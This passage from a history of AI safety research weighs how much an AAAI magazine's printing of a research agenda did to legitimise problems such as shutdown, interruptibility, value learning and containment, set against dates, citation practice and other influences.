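Later papers in mainstream AI venues seem to support the idea that it did. Orseau and Armstrong presented their work on interruptions at a well-regarded conference on uncertainty in AI in 2016. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper on cooperative learning appeared that year at NIPS, one of the two conferences that Grace and colleagues had surveyed, and their off-switch game appeared at a leading general AI conference in 2017. Armstrong and Mindermann presented their argument about irrational people at NIPS in 2018, and Alfonseca and colleagues published their impossibility result on containment in a respected AI journal in 2021.

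The dates make it hard to credit the magazine with much of this. The papers by Orseau and Armstrong and by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were public by mid-2016, within six months of the issue. Russell had been working on inverse reinforcement learning since 1998, and Armstrong on indifference to shutdown since 2010. FLI had chosen its grant winners half a year before the magazine printed the agenda, and the grants drew on money that Elon Musk had pledged in January 2015.

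Citation counts cannot settle the question either, because people who cite the agenda usually give the magazine's volume and page numbers, whether they found it in the magazine or downloaded the free copy. Even a very high count would not show how many people would have cited the agenda if it had been only a PDF on FLI's website.

Other influences were stronger. Burden's history of the field, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (2023), dates its modern period from shortly after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and suggests that publicity for the book may have helped bring in research and money. Burden gives the success of deep learning a similar role. The open letter also carried the names of prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Russell's reputation mattered too, since many AAAI members had learned the subject from his textbook. All of this happened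 within about eighteen months, so nobody can confidently separate the effects.

Existing support in the field probably also helped get the agenda published. By the time the magazine printed it, AAAI's president, one of his predecessors and at least six more members of the sceptical 2008–09 panel had signed the letter, so printing it was no great risk for the editors.

Ontological crises allow a rough comparison because they appear in the companion survey but not in the magazine. If publication there made a problem respectable, they should have attracted less attention than the other four problems. They did attract less at the main conferences, but so did the Löbian obstacle, which the magazine printed. Value learning and shutdown attracted more, and researchers could state both as problems about reinforcement learners and test their answers in small simulated worlds.

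The magazine's own contribution was more modest. It brought the problems to AAAI members who would not have looked at FLI's website, and it gave students an official AAAI publication to cite when a supervisor doubted that corrigibility was a real research topic.
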